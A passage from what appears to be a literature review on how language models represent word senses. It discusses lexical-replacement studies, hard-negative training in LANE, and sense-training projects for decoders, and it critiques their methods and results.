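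Periti, Cassotti and colleagues (2024) built much of what such a test needs for *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements*. They took 4,651 examples from SemCor and replaced the target word with a synonym, an antonym, a broader term or a random word of the same part of speech, where WordNet allowed it. They measured how far the replacement's vector lay from the original's. Synonyms were closer than random words, but antonyms were often nearly as close as synonyms, and for adverbs the two were about equal.

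This covers only half of the comparison, because the original word and its replacement are always tested in the same sentence. It also covers only BERT, multilingual BERT and the base version of XLM-R, none of which was trained on word senses. Periti and colleagues conclude that the models hardly adapt a random replacement to its new sentence, because its distance from the original word stays about the same at every layer. But they divided the distances at each layer by the average for random replacements, so the result for random replacements would stay close to 1 however much the models adapted them.

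Their method could turn CALE's 4,299 synonym test pairs into triples. For each pair, a researcher would copy one sentence and replace its target word with one that fits but means something else. People would need to check the substitutes, because a random word often makes the sentence absurd and the test easier than a plausible substitute like "by bicycle" would.

### Training on the same sentence with another word marked

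In the closest later work, *LANE*, de Sá, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that models trained with markers give a sentence nearly the same vector whichever word is marked, a problem that CoSimLex can't rule out. They did not test CALE.

De Sá and colleagues' remedy is to add harder negative examples to the training. They take a sentence such as "Sound carries well over water", with "carries" marked, make a copy with another word marked, such as "water", and label the pair "different". They also take pairs of sentences whose marked words share a sense and mark the wrong word in one of them. Including these examples from the start made training settle on a poor solution, so they began without them and steadily increased the proportion.

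| Accuracy | WiC | SemCor |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.567 | 0.722 |
| with the added negatives | 0.589 | 0.756 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| with the added negatives | 0.660 | 0.756 |
| XLM-R | 0.705 | 0.759 |
| with the added negatives | 0.721 | 0.759 |

The average gain was about 1 percentage point over three models and five datasets. It was close to zero for DeBERTa-v3, although De Sá and colleagues call the improvement consistent. The models with added negatives also trained for up to 20 passes through the data, and the others for 10 because they stopped improving early.

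These accuracies aren't a good measure of the method, because every test pair has the same word in two different sentences. The plots in *LANE* are more relevant because they show the added negatives moving apart. However, these negatives differ from the "bicycle" case because "carries" and "water" have different positions and grammatical roles, so a model could learn to separate them by recording where the markers are. That would not help with "bus" and "bicycle", which fill the same slot.

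Training a model to resist context bias would require negative pairs in which the sentence stays the same but the marked word changes, as well as CALE's pairs of synonyms from different sentences. Without the synonyms, the model could separate the words in each negative pair by spelling alone, which would bring back word-form bias. The final test should use words and sentences that did not appear in training.

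### Sense training for decoders

The models above are all encoders, but two projects from 2026 apply related ideas to models that generate text. *Decoder-based Sense Knowledge Distillation* (2026) takes synonym and antonym pairs from Wiktionary and Roget's Thesaurus. These pairs relate whole words without the context of a sentence, so they can't distinguish the sense of "coach" that matches "bus" from the sense that matches "trainer".

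*Conceptizer* (2026) separates the senses of a word. For each sense, it lists words that could replace the original in context. It then merges senses whose lists overlap and uses the resulting 9,061 concepts as training targets. One concept joins a sense of "bulwark" to a sense of "defence" because their lists share 25 of 72 words, including "protection" and "shield". Training on these concepts could teach a model to group "bus" with "coach", but the concepts are loose, with a median of 20 words each. If "bicycle" ended up in the same concept as "bus", training would strengthen the confusion that the shared-sentence triple detects.
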